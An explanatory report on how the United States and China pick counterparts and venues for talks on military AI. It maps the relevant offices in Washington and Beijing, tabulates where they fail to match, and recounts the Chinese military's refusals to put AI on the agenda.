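# Who talks to whom: counterparts and venues for US–China talks on military AI

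## What is a counterpart, and why does it matter for talks on military AI?

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted him as saying, "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". As a finance official, Bessent does not command troops or test weapons. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work, so it was unclear whom to ask.

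In diplomacy, a counterpart is the office or official on the other side with a comparable subject, rank and power to make commitments. Talks have a counterpart mismatch when the two sides' representatives differ in subject, expertise, rank or power to commit their armed forces. American and Chinese experts have talked unofficially about military AI since about 2018. Their governments have since tried to talk about AI through soldiers, diplomats and economic officials, and much of the difficulty has been about who talks to whom.

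### What rivals might want to discuss

Governments have no agreed definition of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Armed forces use AI for much more than weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists supply convoys, training, recruitment and medical support among these uses.

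Rivals have more reason to worry about four other uses. Decision-support software sorts battlefield data and proposes plans to a commander faster than a human staff could. Targeting tools identify people and objects in sensor data, sometimes wrongly. For example, a surveillance drone whose training data showed mostly male fighters may mistake a civilian man for a combatant. Early-warning systems look for signs of a missile attack. Uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines can continue a task after losing contact with their operators. Most militaries have little experience with uncrewed systems, and CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) warns that this inexperience could lead to accidents, miscalculation and inadvertent conflict.

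Accidents are the most obvious topic for the owners of such machines to discuss. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a role-play from the unofficial talks between two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hit the other's aircraft and killed the pilot, and its owner had to show that the algorithm had malfunctioned and that the killing was unintended. The players quickly saw that nobody would believe this unless the owner could prove it had done a great deal of safety work beforehand. Because neither government was likely to let the other lead an investigation into its military, the group began drafting standards for how a country should investigate itself and for keeping the failed system out of the field until the fault is fixed.

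Talks about accidents therefore lead to talks about testing, and AI is harder to test than older weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that a system that passes its trials in a desert may fail in snow. An assurance that a system was tested is worth little unless the other side can ask where it was tested and on what data.

In a discussion of signalling in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) also argues that an observer cannot tell directly how much a machine decides for itself, and that a state will struggle to show that a software accident really was one. Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities until 2024, suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared information about naval movements.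 He says the original only mildly lowered the risk of accidental conflict, and he expects the new version to work best in peacetime.

Another risk is escalation. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, asks in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* what would happen if an AI-enabled Chinese warning system wrongly reported an American surprise attack. Beijing might start a war by launching what it believed was a counterattack. Horowitz notes that such a system would have to learn from simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones. One safeguard is a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which Joe Biden and Xi agreed to in November 2024. Interests can diverge even here, since a state that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has some reason to want an automatic trigger.

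Horowitz warns that talking openly about military AI may reveal what a system can do, or help a rival make its own systems more reliable and therefore more effective.

Different subjects require different people. Two leaders can agree on a sentence about nuclear launch with little technical help, but writing a procedure for investigating a drone that killed a pilot requires engineers, lawyers and officers who are willing to share their own records.

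### Four properties

A useful counterpart has four properties. The *subject* of the talks must fall within the responsibilities of the counterpart's office. Someone in that office needs the *expertise* to understand and answer technical questions. The other side must accept the official's *rank* as equal to that of its own representative. The official also needs the *power to commit*, which in military matters means that the armed forces will do what the official promises.

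Suppose an American test engineer asks a Chinese diplomat whether a Chinese uncrewed boat that loses its radio link stops, goes home, or carries on towards whatever it was following. The answer might keep a destroyer captain from opening fire. The diplomat is well briefed on AI principles but does not know the answer and has no standing to demand it from the navy, so the question goes into the minutes unanswered.

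A Chinese naval engineer in the diplomat's place would know the answer but might not be allowed to give it. An admiral could give it, and could even promise that the boats will stop, but without an engineer present might promise something the software cannot do. A trade negotiator with access to the leader might be able to get an answer from the navy, but would first need a reason to bring up boats in a meeting about tariffs.

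The example is invented, but diplomats do face this problem. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) is a state ministry, while the People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party. Allen argues that the MFA is therefore not a direct equivalent of the US State Department and has trouble speaking for the PLA with authority. Xi leads both the Party and the state, but a diplomat cannot refer every question about a boat to him.

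Rank has stopped meetings, even though it sounds like the most trivial of the four. By May 2021 the US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, had tried three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA. Chinese media alleged that Austin had ignored protocol by not asking for the defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*, found the failure surprising because an earlier secretary, James Mattis, had met Xu only three years before. Protocol may have been the real objection or only a pretext. Haenle puts more weight on the general tension between the two countries.

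The Chinese have also complained about rank. In 2023 Washington sent a more junior official to the Xiangshan Forum, a Chinese security conference, than it had in 2019. The South China Morning Post's *Lloyd Austin’s absence at Xiangshan Forum a ‘missed opportunity’ for Pentagon* reported that a Chinese officer there asked whether the US defense secretary's wish to meet senior officers was "real or fake".

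Haenle, who served as a China director in the White House, sees a key weakness in the US–China crisis lines: the officials at either end do not always have authority to negotiate for their governments. Top-level intervention, rather than working-level channels, defused the 2001 crisis over an American EP-3 spy plane. But he also recalls that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve a 2009 incident in which Chinese fishing vessels harassed the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable*. Working-level officials can sometimes settle a dispute without their leaders, at least when it involves a familiar question about ships.

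Questions about AI are seldom familiar, and this produces an expertise–authority gap, in which the people who understand the technology are not the people who can commit the state. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, describes a related problem among China's civilian agencies. He writes that the people best placed to engage with Americans often hold little real power, and that powerful people often have neither the experience nor the inclination to engage. By experience he means practice with foreigners rather than technical knowledge, and he calls parts of his analysis informed speculation. Still, anyone planning a meeting on military AI could face both problems.

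One person need not have all four properties, because delegations usually draw on several organisations under one or two leads. An admiral can bring an engineer, and a diplomat can bring both if the armed forces agree to send them, though a diplomat with no authority over the armed forces cannot require them to.

### The venues

A venue is the channel in which a subject comes up, and it is defined by who leads it and what else is on its agenda.

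The defence track consists of official talks between defence ministries or armed forces. It can produce working rules for how forces behave near one another, because the participants belong to the institutions that would follow them. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon) describes a recent pairing in its *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Alvaro Smith, the deputy assistant secretary for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Major General Ye Jiang, deputy director of the Central Military Commission's office for international military cooperation. Their roles match fairly well, since both handle relations with foreign militaries, but neither man's title has anything to do with AI.

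Foreign ministries or a leader's national security staff run the official talks on the diplomatic track. These talks can produce agreed wording and prepare commitments for leaders to make. Finance and trade officials lead the economic track, which can produce bargains across a wide range of interests. The US–China AI dialogue took place on this track in 2026, although the officials who lead it command no military forces.

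Talks between leaders can commit each side as a whole, including its armed forces, because Trump is commander-in-chief and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission. Their agreements tend to be short, and officials then have to work out the meaning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the Washington summit of September 2026 resulted in a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. An accident involving a military AI system would seem to fall under both.

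Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between experts, many of them former officials (official talks are Track 1). The members cannot commit their governments, but they can speak candidly and help prepare for official talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in print. The Chinese might say "platform" where an American said "system". The American members met Pentagon officials before their 2024 session in Thailand and planned to report back afterwards. One participant doubted that AI would have reached the agenda of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track 2. Participants have an interest in thinking so, but the account is plausible because officials rarely bring an unfamiliar subject to a president without preparation.

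### Venue and counterpart are one choice

A government's choice of venue largely determines its counterpart. Sheehan reasoned that, because Bessent appeared to be leading the US side of the 2026 dialogue, the most logical counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic relations with Washington. He Lifeng used to run the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and a protégé of his runs it now, so Sheehan also saw the commission as a logical choice to lead the Chinese delegation. Each step is sensible, but none of the bodies Sheehan recommends as counterparts, for any subject, is a military one.

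The pairing of Bessent and He also predated the AI dialogue. When the two governments set up trade talks in May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named He to represent China, and Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to represent the United States. By September 2026, CBS News' *Bessent meets with Chinese counterpart ahead of Trump-Xi summit* referred to He in its headline simply as Bessent's "Chinese counterpart". If Trump had given AI to his Secretary of War, the search for a counterpart in Beijing would have started with the defence minister or a general on the Central Military Commission, and perhaps revived the old argument about which of them was the right choice.

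The choice of counterpart also affects which other issues are discussed alongside military AI. In defence talks, these are crisis communications and strategic stability. In economic talks, they are tariffs and chip licences. In the interview where Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement, he also discussed China's access to Nvidia's H200 chip and said, without giving specifics, that Trump and Xi had talked about trade policy. He said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding.

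Both governments have to agree on who meets whom. Sheehan writes that the United States cannot pick its counterparts or set the agenda on its own, because the Chinese side will have its own view of whom to meet. A government that dislikes the proposed match can decline the meeting or send somebody junior. A reluctant government can therefore avoid talks on military AI without objecting to the subject, by saying that the other side has asked for the wrong person.

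## Which offices in Washington and Beijing handle military AI, and where do they fail to match?

In Washington, one office writes the rules for autonomous weapons, another supplies AI software to the troops, and a third buys drones. The commanders who would use these systems in a crisis work outside those offices, but commanders and office staff all answer to the Secretary of War, who can send any of them to a meeting. In Beijing, the PLA does its AI work inside a Party hierarchy, and the officials who talk to foreigners about AI mostly work outside that hierarchy.

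### Washington

The China desk in the Pentagon's policy office manages relations with the PLA. Alvaro Smith, who heads the desk, met Major General Ye Jiang in December 2025, and meeting Chinese officers is a normal part of the job. The Diplomat's *The Resumption of China-US Military Dialogue and the Limits of the Thaw* reports that Michael Chase, who held the post in 2024, led the American delegation to that year's Xiangshan Forum. Xanthi Carras, a more junior official who was a director for China in the same policy office, attended the 2023 forum. The desk can arrange meetings and negotiate procedures, but it has no authority over how a weapon behaves because it doesn't command forces or build weapons.

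The policy office also manages Directive 3000.09, the American rule on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines for making failures rarer and less harmful. It is public, and it binds the whole department because the deputy secretary of defense approved it. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The reviews will give American officials something new to explain to the Chinese each year, though the explanations may go out of date quickly.

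The policy office could therefore send one person who knows the PLA and another who knows the rules on autonomy, but neither is likely to know in detail what a particular piece of software does. People with that knowledge are more likely to work in the Pentagon's AI office, which the department has moved and renamed since the summer of 2025.

The Pentagon formed the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) in late 2021 by merging several organisations, according to the news site MeriTalk. One was the Joint AI Center, where Allen and Shanahan had worked. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official. In August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office promised in a notice that the move would speed up the department's use of AI (CDAO, 2025). Feinberg's memo gave much the same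 purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

Some analysts warned that the move could bury the Pentagon's AI work, but Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy head, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it positioned the office to work faster. Both could be right. A lower place in the hierarchy may not slow software delivery, but it makes the head of the office harder to match with a Chinese general when both sides are already sensitive about rank.

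Early in 2026 the Pentagon grouped the AI office with several other bodies under Emil Michael, the under secretary and the department's chief technology officer. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* lists among them DARPA, which funds advanced research, and the TRMC, which looks after test ranges. Because Michael oversees AI software, research and test facilities, he would be one of the better people for Chinese officers to ask about how the American armed forces test their AI.

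On 13 November 2026 the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which reprints the announcement, describes the office's job as getting AI tools to troops quickly and on a large scale. The announcement mentions no diplomatic role. The office also houses the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that commanders use to follow a battle and combine intelligence.

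Eleven days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website listed only two officials, Mapes and the office's head, Cameron Stanley. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that this "isn't a minor detail". He was thinking of Congress, industry and American troops, but a Chinese officer would also have difficulty identifying a counterpart.

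Uncrewed systems have a separate manager. A July 2026 memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, put one official in charge of developing, buying and fielding them. The job covers smaller aerial drones, ground robots, boats and underwater vessels, along with their autonomy and AI. If a Chinese officer asks what an American uncrewed boat does after losing its radio link, the portfolio manager should be able to find out, unless the boat belongs to an existing Navy programme that the memo leaves outside the manager's authority.

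The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced on 30 September 2026. It will be a functional combatant command, which means it will command forces for one kind of warfare rather than one region. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) links the command to worries that the Pentagon buys technology too slowly. Owen West, the new head of the portfolio for uncrewed systems, is helping to build it and reports directly to Hegseth, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026).

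The command was still taking shape on 2 December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps. Once it is operating, it may be the best American counterpart for questions about autonomous weapons, because it would combine expertise, command of forces and a rank that a senior Chinese general could accept. It would still need permission to talk to the PLA.

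Senior American officers already talk to the PLA, but not as AI specialists. In December 2023 General Charles Q. Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held a video call with General Liu Zhenli, chief of the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department. The Diplomat dates the return of military communication to that call. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan, commander of the PLA's Southern Theater Command.

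As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Brown advised the president with the support of the Joint Staff but commanded no forces. Paparo commanded the ships and aircraft that meet Chinese ones in the Pacific. A commander in his position can order that his drones be kept at a distance from Chinese forces, but he cannot change the Pentagon's policy on autonomy or make promises for another region.

Outside the Pentagon, the State Department's arms control bureau has the best claim to handle military AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, lists strategic stability, escalation risk and emerging technology among the bureau's responsibilities and calls it the natural home for the arms-control side of an AI dialogue. The State Department also had a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, who helped lead the American delegation to AI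 talks in 2024, but the post ended with the change of administration. Although talking to foreign governments is the department's job, it can make promises about American weapons only once the Pentagon has agreed.

The National Security Council (NSC) staff, who work for the president and coordinate the departments, are partly responsible for getting the Pentagon to agree. They have no command authority, but they have access to people who do. In 2024 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, met General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, during a visit to China. Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, had tried and failed to arrange talks at that level in 2021.

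### Beijing

China's Central Military Commission commands the PLA, while the Ministry of National Defense mainly represents it to the outside world. An American defense secretary might expect to deal with the defense minister, and Austin met the minister, Dong Jun, in Singapore in 2024. But The Diplomat considered Sullivan's meeting with Zhang Youxia significant because a vice chairman of the commission has more authority than the minister.

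An announcement in January 2026 showed how little the ministry decides. The ministry's spokesman told reporters that the Party's Central Committee had decided to investigate Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli for serious violations of discipline and law (Jiang, 2026, *Senior military officials under investigation*).

The commission's Office for International Military Cooperation, where Ye Jiang is deputy director, has a remit that suits talks on crisis communications, and it can carry messages to the rest of the PLA. However, it does not command ships or aircraft, and it does not specialise in AI.

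The PLA's Joint Staff Department is the nearest equivalent of the American Joint Staff. Liu Zhenli, as its chief, had a stronger position than the American chairman because he also sat on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. An agreement with him would have carried weight, but he would have needed technical advice to know whether the PLA's software could meet its terms.

The commission's Science and Technology Commission has the clearest connection with AI. Asia Society says it works through local "rapid response groups", which date from 2018 and are active in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. The groups look for breakthroughs in private companies and connect them with military users. They also help the PLA follow frontier AI and pass assessments up to its leaders. The Science and Technology Commission is therefore a good place to find Chinese officers who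 understand the technology, but those officers do not necessarily approve autonomous weapons, run the software that commanders use, or have permission to discuss either with Americans.

It has also become hard to know who holds the senior posts. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) calls the January purge one of the most significant in the PLA's history. Zhang had received Sullivan and Liu had taken Brown's call, so American officials lost two of their most senior contacts in one day. Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) reported that the legislature removed both men from their state posts in late August. That left two active members on a commission that used to have seven, according to Reuters' *China removes two top generals* (2026). CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts six members Xi has purged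 since about 2023, including two former defence ministers.

Only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, a vice chairman, remain. Zhang joined the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, in October 2026. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) notes that he also has a post in the body that polices discipline inside the armed forces. He has the rank to meet an American defense secretary and can speak to Xi, but he would presumably depend on his staff for technical questions about AI.

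Further down, newly promoted generals had taken over key commands by August 2026, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Outsiders sometimes have to guess who is in charge. Erickson (2026) identified Vice Admiral Zhang Zheng as the navy's acting head because he sat in the commander's usual seat in a video of Spring Festival greetings. CCAS, an Indian research centre, names Cui Yuzhong instead. The accounts may describe different months, but an American admiral with an urgent question about an uncrewed boat would need to know which officer to call.

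The purges seem to have done less harm at the working level. Smith and Ye met during the purges, and Asia Society found signs that the Science and Technology Commission's local groups had kept working, even though the Chinese Academy of Sciences had dropped the commission's former head, Liu Guozhi, from its list of members in March 2026. The greater harm is the loss of people who could make promises on the PLA's behalf. An acting commander may also hesitate to offer a foreigner anything new while investigators are looking at his superiors, though that is a guess.

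The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) has a more visible AI official, the head of its Department of Arms Control, who holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan expects this department to run the Chinese delegation if the MFA leads future AI talks. He would consider that an improvement on 2024, when the department for North American and Oceanian affairs led. Officials in that department know the United States well, but arms control officials are used to discussing weapons. However, the coordinator handles AI matters only within the MFA and has no say over the PLA.

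The Party's foreign policy body, the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, took part in the 2024 talks. Sheehan would like more Party commissions involved because political power in China lies with the Party. Like the PLA, the Central Foreign Affairs Commission belongs to the Party, but it handles foreign policy, and the armed forces take their orders from the Central Military Commission.

### Why the foreign ministry cannot speak for the PLA

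The basic reason, as Gregory Allen argued for CSIS, is that the PLA belongs to the Party, the MFA belongs to the state, and the two have no common superior below Xi.

Suppose American diplomats ask the MFA whether a Chinese early-warning system can alert senior commanders before a human has checked the data. The MFA's arms control department does not know, so it asks its minister to ask the PLA. The minister answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, which does not command the PLA. The officers who know the answer report through their own superiors to the Central Military Commission. If they refuse to reply, the minister has to take the question to Xi or drop it.

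Like the MFA, the State Department does not command its country's military. The secretary of state cannot order the Navy to disclose anything, and the State Department's and Pentagon's chains of command also meet only at the president. If the argument were only about who can give orders to whom, the MFA and the State Department would be in the same position.

Washington and Beijing differ in how they handle a question before it reaches the leader. American diplomats normally clear their position with other departments before a meeting. If the Pentagon objects to a sentence, the NSC staff try to settle the dispute, taking it to more senior officials if necessary. This can be slow, and the Pentagon often gets its way. But once the Pentagon has agreed to a sentence, the diplomat who reads it out also speaks for the armed forces.

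Civilian control makes clearance easier in Washington. The Secretary of War is a civilian, and the policy office under him writes the rules for autonomous weapons. He sits in the same cabinet as the secretary of state, and the two can settle many disputes between themselves. Xi is the only civilian on the Central Military Commission, so a Chinese foreign minister has no civilian colleague who runs the PLA day to day and could tell a reluctant general to answer.

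The MFA's low rank adds to the problem. Asia Society writes that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the institutions that manage Chinese AI, including the PLA. The head of an MFA department can ask a general for information, but the general doesn't have to provide it. An American diplomat of similar rank is not much more powerful than an admiral, but can ask the NSC staff to call a meeting that the admiral's department has to attend.

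The Americans also publish more about military AI. A State Department official can share Directive 3000.09 without asking permission. Allen writes that the United States knows very little about how the PLA tests its AI or what procedures it has for preventing accidents. A Chinese diplomat who wants to reassure the Americans therefore has less to show them, even when the PLA isn't refusing to help.

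Allen's explanation needs qualifying because the Party runs the state as well as the army. Sheehan points out that the Party controls state bodies through reporting lines or through Party committees inside them, so the MFA is hardly independent of the organisation that owns the PLA. The Central Military Commission also exists in a state version, which is why the legislature had a part in removing Zhang and Liu. But the Party had opened the investigation seven months earlier, so the legislature was following the Party's decision.

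The lack of a connection between diplomats and generals therefore matters more than the label "state ministry". Someone close to Xi could in principle connect them. Asia Society suggests that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, might become important in AI talks because he holds positions in the Party's commissions for national security and cyberspace. He could perhaps carry a diplomat's question to the armed forces, but foreigners cannot see whether anyone does this routinely, so they cannot rely on it.

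Allen, a former Pentagon official, concludes that nothing can replace direct talks between the Pentagon and the PLA. His view partly reflects the PLA's two refusals to discuss AI during his time there. But one can accept his account of the Chinese system without fully accepting his conclusion, because the MFA can prepare a promise for Xi to make, and Xi's promise binds the PLA. The MFA cannot, however, explain how the PLA will carry out that promise.

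### The expertise–authority gap

A reliable link between diplomats and generals would not close the gap between expertise and authority. Asia Society described that gap in talks on frontier AI safety (the dangers of the most advanced general-purpose models), not in talks between armed forces, so its main examples are civilian.

The US office with the most expertise in testing such models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others voluntarily let it examine their models, but it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days. The National Security Agency has far more influence in Washington, but Asia Society says security agencies are less well equipped to test how a model behaves.

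China has a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration can require companies to register their models and submit to security assessments, but no Chinese body both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority across all the areas they affect. The nearest thing to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, not a government agency. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not. An American official looking for CAISI's Chinese counterpart would therefore find several institutions, with none clearly in charge.

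Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition are fundamental, but argues that bureaucratic weakness helps explain why talks can fail to produce results even when leaders want them. Better-matched offices will not persuade the PLA to discuss military AI if it has decided not to, but if Xi tells it to talk, how well the offices match will affect how much the two sides can get done.

The gap should in one way be easier to close inside a military, because an admiral can order a naval engineer to attend a diplomatic meeting, while the companies that build frontier models can decline to send their engineers. Asia Society also gives an example of experts working within a powerful security agency. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to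 see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

Contractors hold some of the expertise on military AI because armed forces buy much of their software. Palantir's engineers, for example, may understand parts of Maven better than anyone in uniform. Secrecy is also an obstacle. When the White House set up a process in June 2026 for testing the cyber abilities of new models, it classified the benchmark because publishing the thresholds could reveal what American cyber forces can do. Military engineers have the same problem with their own tests, since the results that would most reassure the other side may also be the most useful to it.

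Neither of the main published guides to Chinese counterparts solves this problem. Sheehan suggests Chinese bodies for the subjects that an AI dialogue might cover: the Cyberspace Administration for mandatory testing, the National Development and Reform Commission for general AI policy, the Ministry of Science and Technology for long-term scientific questions, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for industrial standards, and the MFA for international governance. His list omits military AI. He was preparing for a civilian dialogue, probably led by Bessent and He Lifeng, so the omission does not prove that no suitable office exists.

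Asia Society gives the PLA responsibility for military risk, but it describes the PLA's work on AI as a "parallel channel" and does not propose an officer to lead talks about it. Someone planning a meeting on military AI could use the two guides to find Chinese officials who are used to holding talks and others who know the subject, but not an office that clearly does both.

### Pairing the offices

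The closest match is between the Pentagon's China desk and the Office for International Military Cooperation, which do similar work and already meet. Both would have to bring in experts to discuss AI, but that is easier than finding a new channel. The Chinese arms control department cannot speak for the PLA, so it is a weaker match for its American counterpart than it appears.

The Super Intelligence Office is the hardest to match with a Chinese counterpart. The Chinese official whose title sounds most like Stanley's is the coordinator for AI affairs, a diplomat with no control over military software. The Joint Staff Department is closer to the commanders who would use such software, but it deals with military operations in general, and its last chief was removed in the purge. CnAISDA has experts, but they are civilians.

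That leaves the Science and Technology Commission, which overlaps with the American Super Intelligence Office because both connect new technology with military users. But the commission's groups mostly look for promising inventions, so they are more like the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to the technology industry. The Super Intelligence Office has to get software working across the armed forces and keep it working. An American who wanted to ask how the PLA updates a targeting tool after an error could start with the commission, but might well find that someone else has the answer.

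A meeting between the two could also settle little. Stanley's office supplies software, the policy office writes the rules on autonomy, and commanders decide how to use the software. He could explain how the Pentagon tests a system and what the system's limits are, but he could not promise that an admiral will keep it switched off near Chinese ships. His office also has little reason to be open with a rival. When it took its new name, Stanley described its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain". A Chinese officer would probably not see it as a neutral partner on safety, and an American would have the same doubts about the Science and Technology Commission. Both bodies would probably be more useful as advisers to delegations led by others.

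The table pairs each American office with its nearest Chinese equivalent. The last column gives the property that one or both sides lack.

| US office | Nearest Chinese equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of War | Defence minister by title; vice chairman of the Central Military Commission by power | Power to commit, if the minister comes; technical expertise, if the vice chairman comes |
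| Pentagon policy office: China desk | Office for International Military Cooperation | Expertise in AI, on both sides |
| Pentagon policy office: staff responsible for Directive 3000.09 | No clear equivalent | Subject: no PLA office is publicly known to own a similar rule |
| Super Intelligence Office (formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office and, before that, the Joint AI Center) | Science and Technology Commission, in part | Subject: one supplies software and the other mainly scouts for technology. Power to commit: neither is known to control how commanders use AI |
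| Autonomous Warfare Command (not yet fully set up) | No clear equivalent | Subject: the PLA has no publicly known command of the same kind |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Joint Staff | Joint Staff Department | Power to commit: the chairman commands no forces, and the department lost its chief in the purge |
| Indo-Pacific Command | Southern Theater Command | Expertise in AI, and power to commit forces outside their own regions |
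| State Department arms control bureau | MFA Department of Arms Control | Power to commit: the Chinese department cannot obtain the PLA's agreement through a known clearance process |
| National Security Council staff | Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Power to commit: the NSC staff can bring the Pentagon into an agreed position, but the commission has no known equivalent power over the PLA |

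## What has happened when the Pentagon raised AI with the Chinese military?

By 2022 the Pentagon had asked the PLA twice to discuss AI, and the PLA had refused both times. Gregory Allen, then at the Joint AI Center, made this public, and no Chinese official appears to have contradicted him. Relations between the two militaries have since improved. They met twice in November 2026 alone, but there is no public sign that they discussed AI at either meeting.

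### The defence channels

Either military could raise AI in any of six main channels. The table names officials who have used each one, with the year.

| Channel | American side | Chinese side | Usual subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' calls and meetings | Pete Hegseth, Secretary of War (2025) | Admiral Dong Jun, defence minister (2025) | Military relations in general |
| Joint staff contacts | General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs (2023) | General Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department (2023) | Preventing and managing crises |
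| Theatre commander calls | Admiral Samuel Paparo, Indo-Pacific Command (2024) | General Wu Yanan, Southern Theater Command (2024) | Forces operating near each other |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Alvaro Smith, deputy assistant secretary for China, Taiwan and Mongolia (2025) | Major General Ye Jiang, deputy director of the Office for International Military Cooperation (2025) | Defence policy and military communications |
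| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | Xanthi Carras, principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia (2026) | Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the same office's Americas and Oceania bureau (2026) | How to reach each other in a crisis |
| Maritime safety talks | US military delegation (2026) | PLA delegation (2026) | Encounters between ships and aircraft |

The two countries' defense ministers talk irregularly. Austin's April 2024 call with his Chinese counterpart was part of a wider reopening of talks (Robertson 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), a study of Chinese military diplomacy, reports that Hegseth and Dong held a secure video call in September 2025 and then met at a regional gathering in Malaysia. Afterwards Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military-to-military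 channels (AP, *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*). The Chinese ministry said Dong had asked for stronger "policy-level dialogue" (The Standard, *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump Xi meet*).

The joint staffs have had a formal arrangement since August 2017, when the American chairman, General Joseph Dunford, and his Chinese equivalent, General Fang Fenghui, signed an agreement in Beijing. American officials told Garamone (2017) that it was meant to mitigate crises and would have three-star officers from the two sides communicate directly.

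The maritime talks deal most directly with the daily operations of ships and aircraft. They are held under a 1998 agreement, and the latest round took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), the delegations reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, and exchanged ideas for the 2027 agenda. Such an agenda could easily include uncrewed boats that keep going after losing their radio link, without labelling the subject AI.

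Military channels can go unused. Haenle found that military exchanges of all kinds fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year during Trump's first term. When he wrote in August 2021, there was no public record of a crisis management meeting in more than nine months.

### Two requests and two refusals

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, recommended in its final report that the Pentagon and the Chinese military "discuss AI's impact on crisis stability". That would include the danger of a false alarm from an AI-enabled warning system.

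Allen disclosed the two requests in his 2022 essay for CSIS. He writes that the Chinese military refused both times to allow AI on the agenda. His mention of an agenda suggests that the Pentagon was trying to add AI to existing talks, a smaller request than starting a new dialogue. He gives no dates, so it is unclear whether either request followed the commission's report.

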